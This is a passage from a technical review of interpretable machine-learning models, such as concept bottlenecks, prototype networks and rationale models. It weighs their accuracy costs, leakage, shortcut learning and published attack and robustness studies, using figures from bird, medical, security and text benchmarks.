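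The main experiment compares two models on CUB, using only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model, which has 500 unnamed numbers next to the named concepts and trains with the extra loss, is 73.3% accurate. The other, an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed numbers, is 47.6% accurate. The two models predict the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compares the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five belong to the same concepts, close to the 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks that differ only in their random seed. Without the extra loss, the overlap is 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a strong sign that the leaky model uses concepts much as the strict one does, and asks why it should count as less interpretable.

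If the named concepts in the leaky model support no more than the strict model's 47.6% accuracy, then the unnamed numbers must change the prediction for at least a quarter of the birds. A list of the five largest weights can omit this effect because 500 small weights add up. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with a weight of 2 can add at most 10 points to a species' total, while 500 unnamed numbers with a weight of 0.1 can add up to 50.

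Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. This view is reasonable provided the user knows the explanation is partial. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage can make models less reliable on unfamiliar data and help them learn shortcuts, but regards shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage may be benign, but ask researchers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

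### What each view implies for "free" interpretability

Suppose an ordinary network with the same backbone scores 77% on CUB. The Concept Embedding Model scores 76.9%, so the apparent loss from making the model interpretable is 0.1 points. If leakage counts as a defect, however, the relevant figure is the 69.7% that a probe recovers from the displayed scores, and the loss is about 7 points. With per-image labels, the same model's displayed scores support only 52.2%, and the loss rises to about 25 points.

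A stricter standard might rule out even those scores, because they respond to the species instead of to wings and beaks. The 43% from small patches would then seem the better figure, but subtracting it from 77% would not give the accuracy cost, because some of the loss may come from ignoring the wider image rather than from using concepts. Separating the two would require a BagNet with the same small patches, trained only to name the species, which Saralajew and colleagues' ablation does not include. If that network reached 45%, nearly all of the loss would come from ignoring the wider image, whereas if it reached 70%, most would come from using concepts.

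On Espinosa Zarlenga's view, 76.9% is a legitimate result as long as the leakage is benign. But it supports only the narrower claim that one can add a partial explanation to a network without making it less accurate. As the SENN formula showed, it is always possible to add an explanation that leaves the predictions unchanged, so the claim matters only if the concepts contribute substantially to the predictions. Researchers who take this view should therefore also report the accuracy from the displayed concepts alone. In the experiment with 22 concepts, the strict model's 47.6% roughly indicates that accuracy.

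The two sides disagree more about what "interpretable" means than about the loss of accuracy. The case for leakage starts from the premise that a model restricted to incomplete concepts loses accuracy, so it cannot also support the claim that a model can give a complete explanation without losing accuracy. That claim could hold only where the concepts determine the label, as the radiologists' findings nearly do for the knee X-rays. Even there, Margeloiu and colleagues' joint models leaked, so a researcher would have to show that the model stays accurate with hard concepts and per-image annotations.

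## Prototype networks: accuracy against consistent and meaningful matches

Prototypes in these networks have no names, so they cannot encode information that a name leaves out. But the explanation implies that two patches look alike, and a person comparing them may not see the similarity.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages:

1. Training adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, while the final layer keeps its starting weights. The loss is the classification loss plus λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep. To compute Clst, take the squared distance between an image's patches and the prototypes of its own species, keep the smallest value, and average over the training images. Sep is minus the same average for prototypes of other species. Lowering Clst pulls at least one patch of each clay-coloured sparrow towards a clay-coloured sparrow prototype.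 Lowering Sep pushes its patches away from the prototypes of other birds.
2. Each prototype is so far only a list of numbers. Projection replaces it with the nearest patch representation from any training image of its species, which gives the prototype a picture.
3. Training then adjusts only the final layer, with a penalty on the weights between prototypes and other species. These weights shrink from −0.5 towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning such as "this is a Brewer's sparrow because it does not look like a clay-coloured one".

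To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels.

Projection can change predictions because it moves the prototypes. Chen and colleagues prove a limit for a simplified model in which each prototype counts only towards its own species. With m prototypes per species, the correct species loses at most m ln((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) points, and any other species gains at most the same amount, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and restricts how far the prototypes may move. A correct prediction is safe if its lead is at least twice that limit. For ten prototypes per species, the required lead is at least 13.9 points, even if the prototypes barely move. If the scores in each of ten pairs of prototypes differed by about 2.5 points, as they did for the two sparrow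 heads described earlier, the lead would be about 25 points, which is large enough. The theorem does not cover closer decisions between lookalike species.

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, gives three reasons why people call ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the prototypes are meaningful. Neither Clst nor Sep refers to body parts, so a prototype projected onto a head in one photograph may match a wing in another if their representations are close.

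### The original accuracy results

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet and an ordinary network on the same cropped bird photographs with six backbones. The table lists averages over three runs, ordered by the ordinary network's accuracy.

| Backbone | Ordinary network | ProtoPNet | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | −1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | −2.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 0.3 |
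| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network with the two weakest backbones and less accurate with the other four. Its accuracy varied by only four points across backbones, while that of the ordinary networks varied by almost eight. Six backbones are too few to establish a rule, but the results don't suggest that a better backbone eliminates the accuracy loss. The baselines may have been weak, since Norrenbrock and colleagues later reached 86.7% on the same bird dataset with an ordinary ResNet-50.

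Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to that of the best published networks that used cropped images. A fairer baseline would have been three ordinary networks combined in the same way. The combined model also has 6,000 prototypes, which makes it harder to interpret.

All these figures depend on cropping the photographs to boxes that people drew around the birds. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, four to six percentage points lower than with the same backbones on cropped ones.

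### Matches that people cannot see

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that a ProtoPNet is interpretable only if it scores two patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both directions of this condition.

The first experiment started with a correctly classified photograph of a bird whose head matched a head prototype. An algorithm then changed the pixels, each by at most 8/255, to make the prototype less similar to the head and more similar to another part of the image. The altered photograph looked the same to a person and kept its label, but the head prototype now matched the bird's stomach. For ResNet-18, the attack could move the match for at least one of the five best-matching prototypes in 99.5% of 200 test images.

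The attack on PrototypeDL described earlier also changed the closest prototype without changing the label. In their second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. JPEG compression is a standard way to shrink image files, and it leaves faint marks that most people would not notice. The table shows the effect on accuracy. In the "matching" test, they compressed photographs of the same 100 species. The last column gives the result of compressing random training images of every species instead.

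| Backbone | No compression | Half the species compressed, matching test | Half compressed, original test | Random compression, original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The marks raised accuracy by three to five points because they revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to. When the team removed them, similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell below 50%. The explanations had shown heads and wings, so readers could not see that the match depended on the file format.

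Hoffmann and colleagues say that both of their countermeasures reduce accuracy, but the size of the reduction varies greatly. Random compression during training made the scores much less erratic but did not fully solve the problem. On original photographs, it changed accuracy by between +0.6 and −1.9 points compared with training on uncompressed images. Most of the apparent loss, about five points for ResNet-18 on the matching test, occurs because the model can no longer use a shortcut.

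Adversarial training, the countermeasure to the stomach attack, reduced accuracy far more. It lowered the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34, but accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, respectively. Ordinary networks also lose accuracy under adversarial training, and Hoffmann and colleagues did not train one for comparison. The drop of about 20 points is therefore the effect of adversarial training on a ProtoPNet, and stable matches alone might reduce accuracy less.

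### Scores for consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two scores to measure how often prototypes match inconsistently, which a few examples can't show. Both scores use the body parts marked on each CUB photograph and a box of fixed size around the point where prototype j matches image x most strongly. The list oⱼ(x) has a 1 for every marked part inside the box and a 0 for every other part.

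The consistency score is the share of prototypes that are consistent. A prototype is consistent if the average of oⱼ(x) over the test images of its own species reaches a threshold μ for at least one part. Suppose μ is 0.8 and a species has 30 test images. A prototype whose box contains the beak in 27 of them averages 0.9 for the beak, so it is consistent. If the box contains the beak in 15 images and the tail in the other 15, the prototype averages only 0.5 for each part and is not consistent.

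The stability score is the share of cases in which added noise ξ leaves the list unchanged, so that

oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ),

averaged over images and prototypes. The noise may be random, or an algorithm may choose it to disturb the match.

High scores are necessary for sensible matches but don't guarantee them. A prototype that always lands on empty background gets a list of zeros with and without noise, so it counts as perfectly stable even though it fails the consistency test. A prototype that always lands on the head may respond to the beak, the background behind the head or compression marks. CUB marks each part with a single point, so the scores depend on the size of the box.

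Huang and colleagues also changed ProtoPNet to improve both scores. Early layers of an image network retain more information about location than late layers, so they added a loss that makes the late layers preserve the early layers' pattern of similarities between locations. They also made each prototype count only towards its own species. In ProtoPNet, refitting the last layer can give a prototype a negative weight for its own species, so that a bird's resemblance to a clay-coloured sparrow prototype lowers the score for that species.

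They report that the new model beat earlier prototype networks on accuracy, consistency and stability across three datasets and nine backbones. Among the models they tested, those with higher consistency and stability also tended to be more accurate, and they conclude that this reconciles interpretability with accuracy. The result is good evidence that ProtoPNet's inconsistent and unstable prototypes did not make it more accurate. It is weaker evidence that consistency can be achieved without losing accuracy, because a better-trained network could improve on all three measures at once. The comparison also covers only prototype networks, so a matched baseline without prototypes could still be more accurate than all of them.

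Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, guarantee that there is no loss. They take a finished network, whose last layer has one weight vector v per class, and split that vector into a few prototypes:

v = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

Tan and colleagues first look for patterns that recur in the features of the class's images, and scale them so that their sum is close to v. They then divide the remainder among the prototypes, trying to keep each prototype's heat map (which shows where it matches) similar to what it was. The prototypes now sum exactly to v, so the predictions don't change. On CUB with five backbones, they also report prototypes that are more consistent and stable than those of earlier networks.

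As with the SENN that reproduced a black box, the arithmetic guarantees that Tan and colleagues' method loses no accuracy. The method is useful to the extent that its prototypes are easier to understand than v, but its results can't show that a model can classify birds by recognisable parts without losing accuracy.

### A bird classifier built on cars

If a prototype network needed meaningful prototypes to be accurate, replacing them with irrelevant ones should make it far less accurate. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested this on ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Each ProtoViT prototype consists of up to four patches, and its similarity score is the sum of how closely each patch matches, with a maximum of 4.

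Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT on CUB, then replaced each prototype with the closest match from a set of car photographs and fine-tuned the model. They repeated the experiment with photographs of 13 bird species not in CUB. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
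| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the most accurate backbone, the car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points and did as well as prototypes from real birds. This required careful matching. When the pair simply used car photographs in the projection stage of training, the same backbone reached 74.5%.

The resulting explanations are absurd, but they accurately describe the computation. The model classifies one bird as a least auklet largely because its eye resembles a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes match black wings to black car doors, or orange feathers to orange paint. Some of these pairs share a colour, so a reader would learn a little from them. But the similarity scores evidently supply enough information to identify the species whether or not the pictures make sense. ProtoViT has 2,000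 prototypes, and an image's similarities to that many fixed reference points can describe it in great detail, whatever the points depict. Tapli and colleagues found much the same for concept models, where random strings could serve as concept names.

Baniecki and Biecek's experiment shows that a ProtoViT's accuracy is not evidence that its matches are sensible. Their conclusion that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable" is too strong as a general claim, because a ProtoViT with its original bird prototypes may still show sensible matches.

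### Hidden triggers in medical models

The pair also attacked PIP-Net, a prototype network designed to give short explanations, on photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. This attack assumes that the attacker can retrain the model. They added a small pattern, the trigger, to a corner of each training image and swapped the image's label between benign and malignant, or normal and abnormal. In the disguised version, training also kept the explanation close to that of the unaltered image. In the "red herring" version, training let the explanation change so that the model could show new, misleading evidence.

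With the ConvNeXt backbone on skin lesions, the disguised trigger changed 91.0% of predictions, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The red herring changed 97.3% of predictions and left accuracy at 87.6%. Other combinations of backbone and dataset were harder to attack. On X-rays with ResNet-50, the disguised trigger succeeded 74.6% of the time and lowered accuracy by 5.3 points, which a hospital might notice.

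A hospital that inspected the prototypes in advance would find nothing wrong, because the images that illustrate them contain no triggers. PIP-Net is also supposed to abstain when an image resembles none of its prototypes. In Baniecki and Biecek's tests, this defence failed even without an attack. Models for skin lesions and X-rays accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar data, and never abstained.

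Baniecki and Biecek argue for their other defences but do not test them. PIP-Net has no projection stage, so an attacker cannot swap its prototypes for car parts in the same way. They also recommend concept bottleneck models for secure uses, since a reader can compare a named concept with the image, but they did not attack one. Concept scores can hide a lot of label information, so a concept model may not expose a trigger.

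### Later designs and stronger backbones

PIP-Net, ST-ProtoPNet, ProtoViT and ProtoFM each change a different part of ProtoPNet. To improve accuracy, ST-ProtoPNet adds prototypes close to the boundaries between classes, an idea borrowed from support vector machines. ProtoViT changes the backbone and uses prototypes made of several patches.

PIP-Net is designed to give short, stable explanations. Before it learns to classify, it is trained to represent the same patch similarly in two altered versions of an image, which directly rewards a form of stability. Its last layer has no negative weights, and training pushes most of the weights to zero.

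*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoFM, which combines several of these ideas with a visual foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on a vast collection of images. The foundation model stays unchanged, and only about a million parameters are trained on top of it. These turn its features into prototype scores, which a linear layer with positive weights adds up. Extra loss terms encourage the model to assign a patch to the same prototype after changes of colour and position, and to remove prototypes that matter little.

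Turbé and colleagues compared ProtoFM with earlier prototype networks by adapting the consistency and stability scores to FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts have exact outlines. The outlines avoid the problem of CUB's single points. They report that ProtoFM has competitive accuracy and does better than existing models on a range of interpretability measures. This is encouraging, since its training targets stability and sparsity. But measuring how much accuracy the prototypes remove would require comparing ProtoFM with an ordinary linear classifier on the same frozen features, because the foundation model may add more accuracy than the prototypes remove.

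The same caution applies to ProtoViT. Its 87.2% accuracy on CUB is seven points above the best single ProtoPNet of 2018, but ordinary networks have also improved. Galliamov and colleagues report 91.9% for one with a different backbone and training method.

The car experiment also suggests that a strong backbone can hide the loss of accuracy. Replacing the prototypes with car parts lowered accuracy by 6.7 points with DeiT-Tiny, the weakest backbone, and by 1.5 points with the strongest. As the features improve, accuracy depends less on what the prototypes depict. A small accuracy gap on a strong backbone may therefore mean either that the prototypes are good or that they hardly restrict the model.

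### Fewer prototypes, less accuracy

Using fewer prototypes makes a model easier to read but gives it fewer to compare inputs with. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of prototypes in XSEC, a prototype network for tabular security data. A learned mask limits each prototype to some of the columns, and the explanation ranks the columns by importance. The baseline is an ordinary neural network of the same general type as XSEC's encoder.

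| Task | Baseline | 3 per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | 20 per class | 30 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDFs | 99.85% | 50.00% | 90.05% | 98.95% | 99.70% | 99.80% |
| Phishing websites | 96.10% | 50.00% | 56.75% | 93.85% | 95.30% | 95.15% |
| Network intrusion | 99.42% | 62.65% | 86.05% | 99.15% | 99.33% | 99.47% |
| Malware families | 95.72% | 23.25% | 23.08% | 94.79% | 95.13% | 95.23% |
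| Network attacks | 99.92% | 25.00% | 99.25% | 99.92% | 99.83% | 99.87% |

Shreekumar and colleagues use ten prototypes per class and describe the loss of accuracy as small. The loss is small in percentage points, but the error rate on PDFs rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. Using twenty prototypes removes most of that gap.

The collapse with three or five prototypes looks like failed training. With three, the PDF model classified every file as malicious, and the malware model assigned nearly every sample to one family. The team changed only the number of prototypes and kept the other settings they had chosen for their standard models, so better tuning might fix some of the models with few prototypes.

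On phishing websites and malware families, the explanations were most faithful with ten prototypes per class and became less faithful with more. The team tested this by randomising either the highlighted columns or all the others and measuring how predictions changed. For these two tasks, going from 10 to 20 prototypes improved accuracy but reduced faithfulness.

XSEC's perfect "stability" score does not belong in this comparison because it means only that the same model gives the same explanation when run twice on the same input. Most of the methods the team compared it with also do this.

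### How many prototypes guarantee a prediction

A ProtoPNet for birds has 2,000 prototypes but usually shows a reader only the ten or so with the highest similarity scores. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a list is enough to determine the prediction. They illustrate the problem with a classifier for two kinds of penguin.

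| Prototype | Score in this image | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor gets 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 points and the royal gets 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the model predicts a royal penguin. An explanation that shows only the best match would read "because of the royal's beak", with a score of 8. This implies that every other score is 8 or less. But another image could also score 8 for the royal's beak, with 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the neck patch. The emperor would then win by 137 to 115, but the explanation would be the same.

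Adding the next-highest score, 3 for the neck patch, is enough to guarantee the prediction. All remaining scores must now be 3 or less, so even if the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal's crest scores 0, the royal wins by 95 to 81. The neck patch helps guarantee this result, even though it is evidence for the emperor, because it limits how high the remaining scores can be.

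Soria and colleagues' algorithm does the same for real networks. It adds prototypes in order of score until no possible values for the remaining ones could change the prediction. The next table gives the average number of prototypes that ProtoPNet needed on seven datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy | All predictions | Correct ones | Wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
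| Stanford Cars | 90% | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pet | 82% | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB (birds) | 84% | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 72% | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62% | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

On CIFAR-100, an explanation needs about nine-tenths of the model's initial 1,000 prototypes to provide a guarantee. Soria and colleagues infer that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations are misleading. The averages don't quite support "nearly all", because correctly classified cars need 12.3 prototypes on average and many could need ten or fewer, though ten is clearly far too few for birds.

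The guarantee is also stricter than many readers need. The algorithm lets every unlisted score take its worst value at once, even if no photograph could produce that combination. Prototypes have fixed distances from one another, which rules some combinations out. If a patch is 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 1.0 from another, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the second. Soria and colleagues built a second algorithm that uses this constraint. Its explanations list pairs of patches and prototypes, and they still needed 671 pairs on average for correctly classified birds. For misclassified birds they needed all 98,000 pairs, so the guarantee required describing the whole image.

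The size of the guaranteed list depends heavily on the network's design. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other prototype networks. TesNet compares the directions of feature vectors instead of the distances between them. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average score from its highest one, so a prototype that matches everywhere in an image gets a low score. The table gives accuracy, followed by the average number of prototypes in the shortest guaranteed list. The TesNet figure for pets is calculated from the share of prototypes the paper reports.

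| Model | Birds | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9%, 314 | 89.3%, 99 | 82.8%, 199 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5%, 67 | – | – |
| PIP-Net | 82.7%, 18 | 88.7%, 30 | 80.5%, 103 |
| TesNet | 86.8%, 58 | 93.2%, about 16 | 81.9%, 295 |

Two restrictions keep PIP-Net's lists short. For each patch, the prototype scores must add up to 1, so a patch that strongly matches one prototype can only weakly match the others. Most of the model's weights are also zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class. PIP-Net is less accurate than ProtoPNet by 1.2 points on birds, 0.6 on pets and 2.3 on flowers, which is a modest loss given that its lists are between half and a seventeenth as long.

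On birds and pets, TesNet is more accurate than ProtoPNet and its predictions can be guaranteed with shorter lists, so a design with shorter lists isn't necessarily less accurate. ProtoPNet's long lists are at least partly due to its design. None of these comparisons includes an ordinary network, so they only show how much accuracy is lost by choosing one prototype network over another.

A list of ten prototypes can still be useful if readers treat it as a list of the largest contributions and not as a guarantee of the label. In the penguin example, the royal's beak supplied 80 of the winner's 115 points, so naming it identifies the main contribution, but another penguin with that beak might get a different label. Even a full guarantee doesn't make the individual matches meaningful, because the algorithm uses only scores and weights and could certify a list whose matches make no sense to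 a reader.

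## Changed data and human correction: where interpretable models may gain

Most of the accuracy losses so far were measured on test data collected in the same way as the training data. A model can score well on such data by using shortcuts, like the word "portable" in the chest X-rays, so these tests can overstate the accuracy loss of a model that cannot use shortcuts.

Suppose a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs. An unrestricted model that uses only the background is 95% accurate. A model restricted to using only the bird is 90% accurate, so its accuracy cost is 5 points. In a new collection where half the backgrounds match, the unrestricted model drops to 50% and the restricted one stays at 90%, so the cost becomes −40 points. The restricted model is more accurate whenever fewer than 90% of backgrounds match. It has this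 advantage only because the restriction excludes the background. Another restriction might lower accuracy by 5 points on the original photographs without improving it on the new ones.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds, the version of CUB with changed backgrounds, to test this. They gave each species its own type of background in the training images and shuffled the backgrounds in the test images, so a species that always appeared against the sky in training might appear on grass in the test. The table compares accuracy on TravelingBirds with accuracy on the original photographs, for which they trained separate models.

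| Model | Original photographs | Changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 37.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 80.1% | 51.8% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Independent bottleneck | 76.0% | 51.8% |

The joint bottleneck is 2.4 points behind the ordinary network on the original photographs and 14.5 points ahead on the changed ones. Koh and colleagues attribute this lead to the many species that share each concept. Birds with black wings appear against many backgrounds during training, so the background predicts wing colour poorly, even though it identifies the species perfectly.

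The advantage is probably real, but 14.5 points may overstate it. The ordinary network was again trained without the concept annotations the bottlenecks used, and this time the comparison omits the network that learned them as a side task. Koh and colleagues used an Inception-v3 for birds, and Norrenbrock and colleagues' ordinary Inception-v3 reached 47.9%, so better training might also close much of the gap.

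A concept list can also include the shortcut itself. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes bottleneck models for the waterbird task that relied on background concepts. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised scores on the worst-performing groups by 0.06 to 0.13, and overall scores by 0.02 to 0.04. The bottleneck did not keep the models from using the shortcut, but its named concepts made the shortcut easy to find and remove.

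*AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) provides a closely matched test by adding masks to an ordinary image network. At several depths, a small extra network selects which locations in the image's internal representation to keep, and the classifier receives only those. The masks show where the evidence for a prediction came from. On the Waterbirds and TravelingBirds data, training also reduced the share of locations kept to 25% or 35%. The table gives accuracy for the same backbone with and without the masks. For Waterbirds, this is accuracy on the worst-performing group, and the percentage after the name is the share of training photographs with matching backgrounds.

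| Dataset | Ordinary network | With masks (range over four settings) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 89.2% | 90.1–90.7% |
| Waterbirds, 95% | 81.6% | 90.7–92.7% |
| Waterbirds, 100% | 39.6% | 73.6–78.1% |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5% | 71.0–77.4% |

The masks did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and they greatly raised it where backgrounds misled the unmasked network. On TravelingBirds, the settings that kept 25% of locations beat those that kept 35% by about six points, which suggests that the restriction itself helps. However, the method also adds layers that combine features from several depths, so a network with those layers but no masks would be a better baseline.

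Higher accuracy did not always mean that the evidence moved onto the bird. With one setting on the 95% version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by nine points while the share of evidence on the bird fell from 68% to 63%.

### Noise and blur

Camera noise, blur and fog are different because a concept list doesn't exclude them. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) compared three bottlenecks that compute concepts from CLIP's image features against a baseline linear probe on the same features. The models were trained only on clean images. The "corrupted" columns give average accuracy over ten kinds of image corruption at medium strength.

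| Model | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 81.4% | 59.1% | 79.7% | 56.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 77.7% | 50.8% | 72.0% | 49.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.1% | 39.7% | 75.5% | 53.2% |
| DCBM | 75.8% | 35.1% | 69.8% | 45.1% |

The probe is more accurate than the bottlenecks in every column. On bird photographs, corruption widens the accuracy gap from 3.7 to 8.3 points for the best bottleneck and from 5.6 to 24 points for the worst. On ImageNet, the gap changes by less than two points. A standard test therefore understates the gap for these bottlenecks on damaged bird photographs.

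Corrupting the images also changed the explanations. At the strongest level, the highest-ranked concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet images and in 89% to 100% of bird images, depending on the model. Some concepts were much less stable than others, so Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable ones and retrained the final layer. This raised accuracy on corrupted birds by 1.8 to 9.5 points, but the best result was about 53%, six points below the probe's accuracy.

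### Text models and distracting sentences

A text model that predicts from a selected rationale could ignore a misleading sentence by not selecting it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, added such sentences to test examples. For instance, they might add "The tea looks horrible" to a positive review of a beer's appearance. They compared two rationale models, VIB and SPECTRA, with a model that reads the full text. Each cell gives the score before and after the addition. The score is F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for all other tasks.

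| Task | Full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC (reading questions) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding answers) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fall less. Users care more about the score on the changed data, and by that standard the result is weaker. VIB finishes ahead of the full-text model on three tasks, with a lead of only 0.6 points on MultiRC. On SQuAD it loses fewer points but still finishes 2.6 points behind, because it started ten points lower.

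The failure on hotel reviews depends on the wording of the added sentence. When the sentence called a car "dirty" or "clean", VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, since those words usually matter in a review of a hotel's cleanliness. When the adjective was "old" or "new", VIB selected it only half the time. Position also matters. On SQuAD, a distracting sentence lowered VIB's score from 77.1 to 72.1 when placed at the end and to 40.9 when placed at the beginning.

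Training VIB on human-marked rationales made its scores fall further under attack, mainly because they started higher. Its scores after the attack were almost the same as without this training on MultiRC and SQuAD, and about a point lower on FEVER. Inserting random Wikipedia sentences during training and penalising the model for selecting them was more useful. This raised VIB's accuracy on attacked FEVER examples from 82.6% to 87.0% and left its accuracy on unattacked examples about the same.

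An explanation may fail even where the prediction holds up. When the distracting sentence came at the start of a FEVER passage, VIB included it in the rationale in 56% of cases, though accuracy fell by only about five points. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) treats the robustness of the rationale as separate from that of the prediction.

### Combinations missing from the training data

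Disentangled concepts might help with a different kind of change, in which familiar factors appear in new combinations. If digits come in ten shapes, five widths and five slants, there are 250 combinations but only 20 separate values. A model that processed each factor separately could in principle learn the 20 values and handle all 250 combinations, which would reduce its estimation error.

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues studied this question in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) and in a 2022 paper on the failures of disentangled models at such tasks. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), Montero and colleagues' later work shows that a model can be highly disentangled and still fail on new combinations when the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another. For example, thickening a 7 changes different pixels from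 thickening a 0. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues put a similarly negative conclusion in the title of their 2022 paper, *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*.

Other results are positive. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) removed certain combinations from the MNIST digits, such as thick 7s or narrow 0s, and the model could still reconstruct them. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), models trained on pictures of simple objects gave sensible concept scores to unseen combinations of size and viewing angle, and could generate pictures of them.

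These successes are only weak evidence of an accuracy gain, because reconstructing a thick 7 is a different task from classifying one. The failures show a flaw in the argument from 20 values. A label predictor can handle any combination of width, slant and shape if it receives the right scores, but the network that computes those scores may get them wrong for an image unlike any in its training data, even when the scores are separated.

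### Correcting concepts by hand

Concept bottleneck models may also gain accuracy because a person can overwrite a wrong concept score. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true values from the annotations. On the knee X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. On birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, in random order. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

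The benefit depends on which concepts the person corrects. In the earlier example with 400 photographs of four species, the most accurate classifier that knew only the corrected values would score as follows:

| Concepts corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Black wing | 55% |
| Black wing and red breast | 55% |
| Black wing and cone-shaped beak | 80% |
| All three | 80% |

Once the wing has been corrected, correcting the breast adds nothing, but correcting the beak adds 25 points of accuracy. No correction can raise a strict bottleneck's accuracy above 80%. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) propose figures like these as a minimum standard, under which a corrected model should be at least as accurate, whatever the input, as a classifier that knows only the corrected concepts.

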